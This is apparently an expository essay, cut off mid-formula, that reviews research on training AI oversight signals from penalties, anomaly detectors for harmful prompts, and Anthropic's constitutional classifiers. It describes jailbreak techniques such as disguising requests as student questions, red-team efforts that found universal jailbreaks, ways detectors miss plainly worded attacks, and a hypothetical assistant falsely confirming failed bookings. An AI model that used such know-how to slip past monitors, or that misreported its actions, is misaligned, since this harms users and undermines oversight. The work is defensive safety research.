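Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in the mode where it answers without first reasoning at length. Penalties alone raised its Pass@1 to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores when it does reason at length. Rewards alone made it worse on MATH. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine what a model already knows and don't teach it entirely new behaviour. Performance declined when penalty-only training went on for hundreds of steps, but adding rewards at a tenth of the weight prevented this.

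*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from training three models for 300 steps. Training with only rewards or only penalties improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but less than training with both. Training with either alone damaged DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from another model's solutions.

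When Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base only by rewarding correct solutions, it learned to guess answers without showing any reasoning. When they only penalised wrong solutions, it made no steady progress and eventually produced some garbled text. They explain that each penalty moves probability from likely tokens to others, which can make irrelevant tokens more common over time. The garbled text counts against Cheng's assumption that a model can rely on its language skills to choose among whatever the prohibitions allow, because here the penalties damaged those skills.

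Still, Tang and colleagues found that models trained only on penalties did better on new problems than models trained only on rewards, even though the penalty-only models' scores on the training problems were lower or grew more slowly. When the researchers varied the balance on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving penalties twice the weight of rewards worked best. Both studies therefore support using both, with more weight on penalties.

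### From mathematics to oversight

A maths checker has the correct answer, so it can penalise every wrong one, including new kinds of mistake. An oversight signal built from bad examples has no correct answer to compare against, so it may miss failures unlike those examples. The experiments used maths checkers, so they only show how well a model learns from penalties when the signal catches every failure. The logit formula suggests that any failures left unpenalised may become more common.

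A model that refuses to answer a maths problem is penalised because a refusal isn't a correct answer. But an oversight signal made only of prohibitions doesn't penalise a model for refusing everything.

Pass@k is also a poor guide to safety when k is large. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any one of 256 attempts is correct, even though a single dangerous reply in that many conversations could be a disaster. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being dangerous, there would be a 92% chance of at least one dangerous reply in 256. Pass@1 is closer to what matters for oversight, and on that measure penalties alone did slightly worse than the best mixtures.

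The method also needs a signal that measures whether a response is wrong in absolute terms. As Zhu and colleagues point out, training with a reward model often subtracts a batch's average score from the score of each response in it. The same response can then be rewarded in a weak batch and penalized in a strong one. Rejections avoid this problem if raters judge each response by itself.

### Learning from harmful replies

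Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied the idea to safety in *Negating Negatives*. They noticed that the preferred responses in a widely used safety dataset were only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and that some were toxic. A model trained to imitate these preferred responses could learn to be harmful, so the researchers discarded them and kept only the responses that people had rejected.

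"Negating Negatives" warns that penalties alone can make a model forget useful abilities, which it calls catastrophic unlearning. Its method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), tries to prevent this by having the model write 11 replies to each prompt. Training makes the rejected response less likely and the model's own replies more likely on average. Some of those replies may be harmful, but averaging reduces the influence of any single one.

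Duan and colleagues trained the language model Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts and used a separate model to score how harmful its answers were. D2O lowered the harmfulness score from 1.36 to −4.27. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains directly on both chosen and rejected responses, lowered it to −1.02 on the same prompts. Even with about 23 times as many human labels, DPO reached only −3.16. But D2O also lowered the model's helpfulness score, from −11.86 to −13.17.

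However, D2O also relies on guidance about what a good reply should look like, although Cheng cites it as a method that learns only from rejected responses. Duan and colleagues had the model write its own replies under instructions, some of them moral, that encouraged harmless and varied answers. The harmfulness score was 1.09 without those instructions, hardly better than the original model's, and −0.91 without the model's own replies. Much of D2O's success therefore came from this guidance, even though no person had to write or label a good reply.

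Duan and colleagues also tested a simpler method that only penalised the rejected responses. It barely improved safety, with a score of 1.21, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 38.6%. This suggests that penalties alone can be weak without being destructive.

In a further test on another model, Phi-3-mini, adding good replies selected with the help of GPT-4o hardly changed the harmfulness score, which went from −15.13 to −15.35, but raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78. This fits Cheng's suggestion that developers should use rejections for safety and keep positive preferences for qualities such as helpfulness.

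### Near misses

Models learn more from some bad examples than from others. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, studied this with multiple-choice questions. They trained one copy of a model on correct answers and another on wrong answers. To answer a question, they chose the option with the highest probability under the first copy relative to the second. The second copy helped to identify mistakes because it had learned to produce them.

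On a test of school science, the original Mistral-7B model got 60% of the questions right. Training a copy on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66%, and combining this trained copy with another trained on the same number of wrong answers raised it to 81%. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one on average. The results were similar when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the copy trained on correct answers with the original model, so all the new training came from wrong answers.

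Hamdan and Yuret then compared three kinds of wrong answer. The first was near misses, such as "salt water" for a question asking which substance is a compound, where the correct answer is table salt. The second was answers to other science questions, such as "reduce the energy requirements", and the third was text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano". Near misses helped most, but even the unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%.

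Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so those answers must help it use knowledge it already has. Part of the gain may instead come from the second copy learning to recognise a style shared by wrong options written for the same test. The correct answer was also always among the options, so ruling out the others was enough to find it. When an assistant writes a reply from scratch, there is no guarantee that the replies it considers include a correct one.

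The results suggest that training data for an oversight signal should include bad examples that closely resemble good behaviour. A false booking confirmation worded just like a true one would probably teach the signal more about deception than an obvious lie. But somebody has to think of false confirmations before writing the example, so such examples are most useful for failures people already know about.

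### One refusal for many requests

Developers who want a model to reject harmful requests must also decide what it should say, and they often teach it a stock refusal. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models learn this refusal as one fixed output for many different inputs, and that later training can easily erase it. They also ran some tests with DPO, which penalises harmful replies, but their experiments with stock refusals only trained models to imitate set replies, so their objection is to the stock refusal and not to penalties.

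Zhang and colleagues first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Half of its replies to the harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among its replies to the harmless requests appeared in only about 1% of them. They then trained models to answer harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a safe reply written for that request.

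The models learned the fixed refusal and the irrelevant sentence equally quickly. Within about 100 training steps, they reproduced either one almost perfectly, even for harmful requests outside the training data. They didn't reproduce the prompt-specific replies word for word, which is unsurprising because every request has a different reply. The experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse much as it learns an arbitrary sentence. It doesn't by itself show that the prompt-specific replies taught a better understanding of harm.

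The size of the training updates supports the same conclusion. On the same harmful requests, the fixed refusal produced an update to the model's output layer about eight times as large as the prompt-specific replies did, and the irrelevant sentence produced one nearly as large as the refusal's. The prompt-specific replies were much closer to what the model might already have written.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the safety training would last by training three models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 harmless requests. The prompt-specific replies explained why a request was harmful and steered the user towards something safer. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that received a harmful answer before and after the second round of training.

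| Model | Stock refusal, before | Stock refusal, after | Prompt-specific reply, before | Prompt-specific reply, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Models trained on prompt-specific replies were safer at both stages, but they still lost much of their safety. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of harmful answers rose slightly more than with stock refusals, so the final advantage came from a lower starting rate. Llama-3-8B gives clearer evidence of a lasting benefit. When Zhang and colleagues trained that model further on maths problems instead, its refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with prompt-specific replies.

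On a separate test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama-3-8B refused 9.2% of the time after training with stock refusals and 9.6% after training with prompt-specific replies, so the improvement in safety didn't come from refusing everything. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effects of the replies' length, variety and connection to the request, and they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

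Prompt-specific replies can also reveal how to do something dangerous while explaining why it is dangerous, a risk that stock refusals avoid. In the Llama-3-8B tests, 20.8% of answers from the model trained on prompt-specific replies contained usable harmful detail, compared with 23.5% from the model trained on stock refusals. But when Zhang and colleagues counted only highly specific detail, the model trained on prompt-specific replies did worse, at 5.2% compared with 4.0%.

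## The case for learning what is normal and flagging the rest

The main argument for anomaly detectors is that they need only examples of normal use, which are much easier to collect than examples of failure. A list of rejected responses can contain only failures that somebody has already seen or imagined. A company that runs a booking assistant can soon collect a million ordinary bookings, but it has no examples of a fault that will first appear next year.

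*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to attacks on language models. Defenders who train a classifier on known attacks have to keep adding new ones, while an attacker needs to find only one kind of prompt that isn't in the training data. A detector trained without examples of attacks doesn't depend on a list of known attacks. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a detector isn't biased towards any particular category of harm.

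The argument also assumes that harmful behaviour looks different from normal behaviour. Ganguly and colleagues believe that attacks must depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for a jailbreak that ends in a string of random symbols, but less so for a plainly worded request for a poison recipe.

### Drawing a boundary around normal cases

An anomaly detector represents each case as a list of numbers, or a point in space. One classical method looks for the smallest sphere that encloses the normal points, then flags anything outside it. A single freak example in the training data could make the sphere enormous, so the method lets some points stay outside at a price. With n training points, it chooses a centre and a radius R that minimise

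R² + (1 / νn) × Σ max(0, dᵢ² − R²),

where dᵢ is the distance from the centre to point i.

The parameter ν (the Greek letter nu) sets the share of training points left outside the sphere. Suppose there are 1,000 points and ν is 0.05, so νn is 50. Raising R² by 1 adds 1 to the first term and takes 1/50 off the second for every point outside. If 60 points are outside, the second term falls by 1.2, so a larger sphere lowers the total. If only 40 are outside, a smaller sphere lowers the total, because reducing R² by 1 takes 1 off the first term and adds 0.8 to the second. The radius therefore settles where about 50 points, or 5%, are outside.

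The one-class support vector machine (SVM) uses a flat boundary instead. It first maps the points into a space with many more dimensions, then looks for a plane that separates most of them from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. If φ(x) is the mapped version of case x, the method chooses w and ρ to minimise

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1 / νn) × Σ max(0, ρ − w·φ(xᵢ)).

The method flags a new case when w·φ(x) is below ρ. Raising ρ by 1 improves the objective by 1 but adds a penalty of 1/(νn) for each training point below the boundary, so ν has the same effect as before. With the most common mapping, which uses a Gaussian measure of similarity, the flat boundary in the mapped space corresponds to a curved one around the original data. A sphere in the mapped space then gives the same boundary.

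In both methods, ν roughly sets the share of normal cases that the detector flags. Neither formula includes any bad cases, so ν can't be used to estimate how many of those the detector will catch.

### Mahalanobis distance

Normal data often vary more in some directions than in others, and measurements may rise and fall together. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. The distance of a case x from the average μ is

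D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where Σ is now the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together.

Suppose a booking assistant calls its calendar 12 times on an average day and receives 10 confirmations. Both numbers have a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.9 because busy days bring more of both. The covariance matrix then has 4 in both diagonal positions and 3.6 in the other two.

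| Day | Calls | Confirmations | Ordinary distance from average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy day | 15 | 13 | 4.24 | 1.54 |
| Calendar trouble | 14 | 8 | 2.83 | 4.47 |

On the day with calendar trouble, calls are 2 above average and confirmations 2 below. This gives

D² = (4 × 2² + 2 × 3.6 × 2 × 2 + 4 × 2²) / (4² − 3.6²) = 60.8 / 3.04 = 20,

and the square root of 20 is 4.47. By ordinary distance this day is closer to average than the busy one. By Mahalanobis distance it is almost three times as far away, because calls and confirmations normally rise together. The measure would reveal the calendar trouble, but not whether the assistant lied to users about it.

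Representing text takes far more than two dimensions. Ganguly and colleagues turned 10,000 harmless texts into lists of 1,024 numbers and found that most lay in a thin shell around the average, with almost none near the middle. Theory predicts such a shell. If 1,024 independent measurements each have a standard deviation of 1, about 90% of cases lie at a distance of between 30.8 and 33.2 from the average. Information theorists call such a region the typical set, and a text can fall outside it by being too close to the average as well as too far away. Mahalanobis distance separated the harmless texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance.

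### Trust The Typical

T3, the method in *Trust The Typical*, replaces the single distance with several local comparisons. It first runs each prompt through three publicly available text encoders, which are models that each turn text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

T3 then compares each test prompt with a reference set of safe prompts. It draws a ball around each reference prompt that reaches its kth nearest neighbour in the reference set, and a ball around each test prompt that reaches its kth nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. Four statistics describe how the balls overlap.

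| Statistic | What it measures for a test prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the prompt lies inside any reference prompt's ball |
| Density | How many reference prompts' balls contain it, scaled by k and the size of the reference set |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the test prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | Whether the test prompt's own ball contains any reference prompt |

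This "recall" is unrelated to the share of bad cases a monitor catches. *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) had already used the four statistics to find unusual images.

Four statistics from each of three encoders give 12 numbers for each prompt. T3 fits a density model to the numbers from safe prompts and gives a high anomaly score to any prompt whose numbers are improbable under that model. The density model is either a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The safe set contained about 40,000 prompts from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, though about 1,000 were enough for an AUROC of roughly 0.9. In a test with a small language model, using T3 to check the output every 20 words slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%.

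The table compares the one-class SVM version with DuoGuard, a guard model trained on harmful examples.

| Benchmark | T3, AUROC | T3, reported FPR@95 | DuoGuard, AUROC | DuoGuard, reported FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.83 | 75.2% |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 17.3% | 0.82 | 93.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45.4% | 0.68 | 99.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 87.6% | 0.85 | 80.6% |
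| XSTest | 0.58 | 87.6% | 0.84 | 78.1% |

T3 had one of its best results on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts. Ganguly and colleagues highlight the contrast with DuoGuard, but two other systems did better than DuoGuard, though still much worse than T3. Perspective API, a commercial service for detecting toxic comments, had an FPR@95 of 51.7%, and the guard model PolyGuard had 53.2%.

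T3 did little better than chance on BeaverTails and XSTest, where many harmful prompts are worded like ordinary questions. The Gaussian mixture version reached 0.73 and 0.68, still well below DuoGuard.

The reported FPR@95 figures are probably the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones, although Ganguly and colleagues define the measure in the usual way, as a share of the safe prompts. In a test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, they report 4.35%, which is 2 of the 46 but no whole number of the 250. In another test, they report 22.17%, which is 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. Lower figures are still better, and the comparisons between detectors still hold, but the 2.0% on OffensEval is probably not the share of harmless prompts that T3 would flag.

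### Harm or an unfamiliar source

In most of these tests, the harmful prompts came from the benchmark and the harmless ones from the same general collections as the training data. A detector that only distinguished social media posts from instructions to an assistant would therefore do very well on OffensEval. The test would also need harmless social media posts to rule this out.

The same problem affects T3's most striking claims about transfer. After training on general prompts, T3 detected breaches of rules about computer code and human resources with an AUROC above 0.99, and toxic prompts in each of 14 languages with an AUROC of about 0.98. A detector that recognized harm across subjects and languages would produce these results, but so might one that flagged most text about code or in Japanese.

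OR-Bench offers a fairer comparison because it includes both harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 of the harmless prompts and tested it on others. The one-class SVM version had an AUROC of 0.934, almost the same as DuoGuard's 0.931. T3 matched a guard model without training on harmful examples, but it didn't have the large advantage it had on OffensEval. It was also trained on the same kind of borderline prompts that the test used, and a developer might not have such prompts.

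Another test used HILL, a jailbreak method that disguises harmful requests as questions from a student. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 such prompts, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that it can catch attacks designed to look harmless. Here too, the safe prompts came from a different collection. A phrase such as "I am studying chemistry" might have made the prompts look unusual, and the test did not include similar questions from real students.

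A prompt's T3 scores also depend on the other prompts in its batch. If reference prompts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and k is 1, every reference ball has a radius of 1. An attack at 5 lies outside all of them, so its precision and density are 0. If the batch also contains a similar attack at 5.5, the first attack's ball has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference prompt. Its recall and coverage are then 0 too, and it stands out on all four statistics. But if the other prompts in the batch are ordinary ones at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the attack's ball has a radius of 2.5 and contains the reference prompt at 3. Its coverage is then 1, as it would be for a normal prompt.

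A benchmark with hundreds of similar attacks may therefore make T3 look better than it would against a single attack in ordinary traffic. In a separate comparison, Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the two statistics that depend on the batch, and the reported FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from 0.1% to 22.5%. Batch size also matters, because the expected recall for normal prompts is k divided by the number of test prompts. With k at 5, it is 0.5 in a batch of ten and 0.005 in a batch of 1,000.

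Checking prompts in batches can be useful if the developer plans for it. Attackers who refine a jailbreak over many attempts can evade checks on single prompts, so *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether a whole batch of prompts differs from harmless traffic. The paper notes, however, that harmless traffic will heavily dilute the attacks.

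### Anomalies inside the model

Chen and colleagues look for anomalies in a language model's activations instead of its text. They record the activations at the last token of the model's reply, so their detector can respond to what the model did as well as what the user asked.

Activations contain thousands of numbers, and anomaly detectors often work badly with so many dimensions. Chen and colleagues therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Theirs has 16,384 features, and in some models a typical reply activates only about 100 of them. Similar replies tend to activate the same features, which Chen and colleagues call local sparsity. Within a typical group of similar replies, 18 to 41 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation.

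The simpler of the two detectors sorts safe replies into 50 to 200 clusters and keeps the 25 to 400 features that are active most often. To score a new reply, it finds the nearest cluster and adds up how far each feature is from its average in that cluster. For example, if three features average 1.2, 0.6 and 0 in the cluster and are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3 in the new reply, the score is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2. The other detector learns which features to keep in each cluster and scores a reply by how badly the autoencoder reconstructs its activations.

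Chen and colleagues tested six language models on requests for harmful content, toxic language and jailbreaks. On the five larger models, the simpler detector's AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. Mahalanobis distance on the original activations was nearly as good, at 0.84 to 0.91, which means much of the success doesn't depend on the new method. Deep SVDD, a neural-network version of the enclosing sphere, never exceeded 0.67.

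A simple classifier trained on labelled harmful examples reached 0.97 to 0.99. Its lead over anomaly detection is larger at a practical threshold. At a 5% false alarm rate on Llama 3 8B, the classifier caught 90.5% of harmful cases and the simpler anomaly detector caught 45.7%. Chen and colleagues regard the difference as a consequence of not knowing the harms in advance. The classifier might lose its advantage on a kind of harm missing from its labels.

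These tests are less vulnerable than T3's to the problem of different sources, because the safe data included refusals of the jailbreak prompts and harmless examples from BeaverTails and ToxiGen, datasets that also supplied harmful examples. But the method still needed some harmful examples, because Chen and colleagues chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which can't be calculated from safe examples alone.

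### A certificate for staying on topic

Developers of a specialised assistant may want to forbid everything outside its subject, harmful or not. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds odd symbols to the request. The paper's method, VALID, sets a mathematical limit on the probability of any given off-topic answer, whatever the prompt.

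VALID adds a small guide model, trained only on text from the permitted subject. The main model proposes an answer y to the prompt x, and the guide calculates the probability of the same answer without seeing the prompt. VALID accepts the answer only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

Here L(y|x) is the main model's probability for the answer, G(y) is the guide's, N is the number of tokens in the answer, and k is a tolerance that the developer chooses. If VALID rejects the answer, the main model generates another. After T rejections, the system declines to answer.

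The limit follows because the system can send y only when the inequality holds. The chance of sending y on any one try is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and over T tries it is at most T times that. An attacker can't raise this limit by changing the prompt, because the limit doesn't depend on the prompt.

Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and an off-topic answer has 10 tokens. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1/256, the limit is 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in a billion. If it gives each token of an on-topic answer of the same length a probability of 1/8, the limit is 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻³⁰, or 2²⁰. This is above 1, so the certificate places no restriction on that answer.

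Stricter limits make the system reject more good answers. Emde and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to answer medical questions, with a guide about one-fortieth of its size. Without VALID, the model scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. When they limited the probability of each off-topic answer in their test set to 1 in 100,000, the score fell to 66.7%. A limit of 1 in 10 billion reduced it to 47.7%.

The certificate limits the probability of each off-topic answer separately, not the total probability of going off topic. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about one in a billion for a system that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. Such a system handles about 315 million requests a year, so any particular off-topic answer should appear less than once a year. But if 1,000 different off-topic answers each had a one-in-a-billion chance, the system could give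 about 315 of them a year. The test set also can't include every off-topic answer, and the limit for an answer outside it might be higher.

The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't detect whether an answer suits the question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that correctly tells users to file a report "once a year" but might give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. A false confirmation of a dentist's appointment would probably pass too, since a guide trained on bookings would assign it a high probability. Emde and colleagues accept that the method is probably better at silencing a model than at aligning it.

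### Unusual and harmful behaviour

The main objection to anomaly detection is that being unusual is different from being harmful. If 40% of harmful requests look just like ordinary ones, a detector that flags 5% of ordinary requests will catch only 5% of that group. Even if it catches all the remaining harmful requests, its recall will be 62%. More normal data can't raise this figure unless the detector also gets information that distinguishes the ordinary-looking harmful requests from the ordinary ones.

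Ganguly and colleagues also tried Mahalanobis distance on the plainly worded prompts in BeaverTails and XSTest, where its AUROCs were 0.25 and 0.23. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that harmful prompts usually looked more normal than harmless ones.

A detector that learns what is normal can also make the opposite error and flag harmless behaviour because it is new. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on two kinds of harmless text missing from the training data, taken from a test of everyday common sense and from ordinary conversations with an assistant. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text, the simpler detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new text, depending on the language model. Its AUROC with the new text included ranged from 0.27 to 0.75.

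A benchmark can hide this error if it counts unusual behaviour as harmful. When Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on WildGuardMix, they treated a prompt as harmful if it was labelled harmful or adversarial. Flagging a harmless request could therefore count as correct if the request had the strange wording of a jailbreak.

Chen and colleagues reply that a few labels can repair much of the damage. Harmful replies and the new harmless ones mostly fell into different clusters, so the team rescaled the scores separately in each cluster. Labelling 1% of the harmful cases and 1% of the new harmless ones raised the simpler detector's AUROC to 0.96–0.99, and it flagged no more than 4.1% of the new harmless text. Even about ten labelled examples of each kind raised its AUROC to 0.73–0.89.

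This remedy is practical, but it requires harmful examples, which the method was supposed to do without. One per cent of the harmful cases was still about 3,100 examples. The labelled harmless examples came from the same two sources as the test data, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle a third source.

Ganguly and colleagues put more weight on choosing the safe data carefully. They tried to separate preferred responses from rejected ones in a dataset of conversations with an assistant, and no method did much better than chance. They blame the preferred responses, some of which contained lists of profanities. Their appendix lists the same dataset as a source of safe prompts for the BeaverTails and XSTest tests, so cleaner data might improve those results too. But someone has to recognise harmful examples to remove them, and cleaning the data won't make a politely worded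 harmful request look unusual.

Both groups also point out that every learned detector depends on its training data. A classifier trained on labelled examples can also fail on unfamiliar harmless text, and the harmful behaviour it learned to detect may change. These are good reasons not to rely on such a classifier alone, but they don't make unusualness a measure of harm. Chen and colleagues explicitly reject using anomaly detectors as standalone replacements for supervised safety systems. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using typicality as a quick first check and a reasoning model for borderline cases. Feng and colleagues have tested anomaly detectors alongside guard models.

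The objection is weakest when the developer wants to forbid anything unusual. When Ganguly and colleagues treated mathematics as normal and subjects such as cooking and philosophy as anomalies, nearly every method worked extremely well, including some that had failed on harmful prompts. Such a detector can keep a maths tutor on its subject, though it may still accept a wrong proof written in the usual style.

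## The case for classifiers trained on both sides of a written rule

Anomaly detectors miss harmful requests that look ordinary and flag harmless ones that look strange. A constraint classifier is meant to avoid both errors by learning from examples of what a written rule permits and what it forbids. Supporters argue that the hard part of oversight is finding the boundary between the two, and that examples from one side alone cannot show where it lies.

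Suppose a developer forbids an assistant from reporting that a failed action succeeded, and the developer's examples of violations are all false booking confirmations after calendar errors. A classifier trained on these and on general conversation could learn to flag every calendar error or every confirmation. Adding permitted examples of honest failure reports after calendar errors, and of confirmations for bookings that succeeded, rules out these shortcuts.

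| Calendar | Assistant's reply | Label | Shortcut it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Confirms the booking | Forbidden | None |
| Success | Confirms the booking | Permitted | Flagging every confirmation |
| Error | Reports the error | Permitted | Flagging every error |

The simplest pattern that fits all three rows is an error followed by a confirmation, which is what the rule forbids. The permitted examples rule out the two shortcuts only if they closely resemble the forbidden ones, so adding a million conversations about gardening would not help.

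### From a constitution to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used this approach at Anthropic to protect Claude models against jailbreaks. They started from a constitution, here a plain-language list of the content the classifier should permit and block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

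One of the constitutions covers chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring, making or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and with evading the controls on them. The permitted list is much longer. It includes school chemistry, batteries and fireworks, everyday requests such as making a sandwich, and harmful requests about other subjects, such as running a Ponzi scheme. Permitting those harmful requests teaches the classifier to apply this one rule rather than to detect harm in general, so other safeguards have to deal with the Ponzi scheme.

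A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies, and another model removes any refusals. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add a large pool of harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms.

Two classifiers learn from this material. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads only the reply and updates its score after every token, so it can stop a reply partway through. In training, it predicts from each partial reply whether the complete reply will be harmful. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, 117 revealed harmful information before the output classifier stopped them.

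Sharma and colleagues measured the value of the permitted list by training classifiers without the examples generated from it, while keeping the general pool of harmless text. Restoring those examples raised robustness to attacks by more than 40%. Harmless examples can help catch harmful requests because they allow a lower threshold. Suppose harmless chemistry questions often score as high as 0.8, so the developer has to set the threshold there, and a disguised dangerous request that scores 0.6 gets through. If training on permitted chemistry brings the harmless scores below 0.5, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.5 and block the request. The classifiers also got worse when the researchers removed only the harmless chemistry, only the harmful requests about other subjects, or only the everyday requests.

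### Testing the first classifiers

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by offering outside testers up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of the methods in their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a practical product.

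The second version covered only chemical weapons and had a longer permitted list, more training data and new thresholds. The researchers tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, some of which used methods absent from its training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They increased the computation required by 23.7%.

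The low refusal rate was therefore measured on a different system from the one that people spent 3,000 hours attacking. Sharma and colleagues also built an improved classifier for the prototype's wider constitution. It wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and stopped more of the testers' recorded attacks than the prototype had. But the testers had designed those attacks against the prototype and had no chance to adapt them to the improved classifier.

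Classifiers can also wrongly flag far more harmless questions near the boundary than averages over ordinary traffic suggest. The chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in the general-knowledge test MMLU, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry to apply the rule.

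In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the chemical-weapons system for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one entry succeeded with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged that week, but in normal use it could have updated them and investigated suspicious users.

### Reading the reply in context

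A classifier that reads only the assistant's reply can't identify a false booking confirmation, because the same words are true when the calendar works. Some dangerous replies also look harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together and checks them repeatedly as the model writes.

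Paid testers attacked the old and new designs. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by just over half, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally vulnerable and each discovery was independent, testers would find two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the new design about a quarter of the time.

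The exchange classifier also took 50% more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a smaller classifier in front of it, which screens all traffic and passes on only the most suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the smaller classifier because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 5.4.

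Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to this two-stage version, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. No attack from the paid programme got the model to answer all eight questions as fully as an unguarded model would. However, according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

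### A probe for the first check

The final design uses a linear probe for the first check. The probe reads activations that the guarded model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing to run. At each token t, it calculates

zₜ = w·ψₜ + b,

where ψₜ is a list of the model's activations from all its layers, and w and b are weights that the probe learns. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 3 means about 95%, and a score of −3 means about 5%.

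A single odd token could cause a false alarm, so in training the probe uses z̄ₜ, the average of the last 16 token scores. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 each score −3, the average is −2.3, which still indicates a harmless exchange. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which needs less memory.

Each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, which creates another difficulty. A harmful exchange may start with a harmless greeting, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that greeting a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty at each token by

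exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ),

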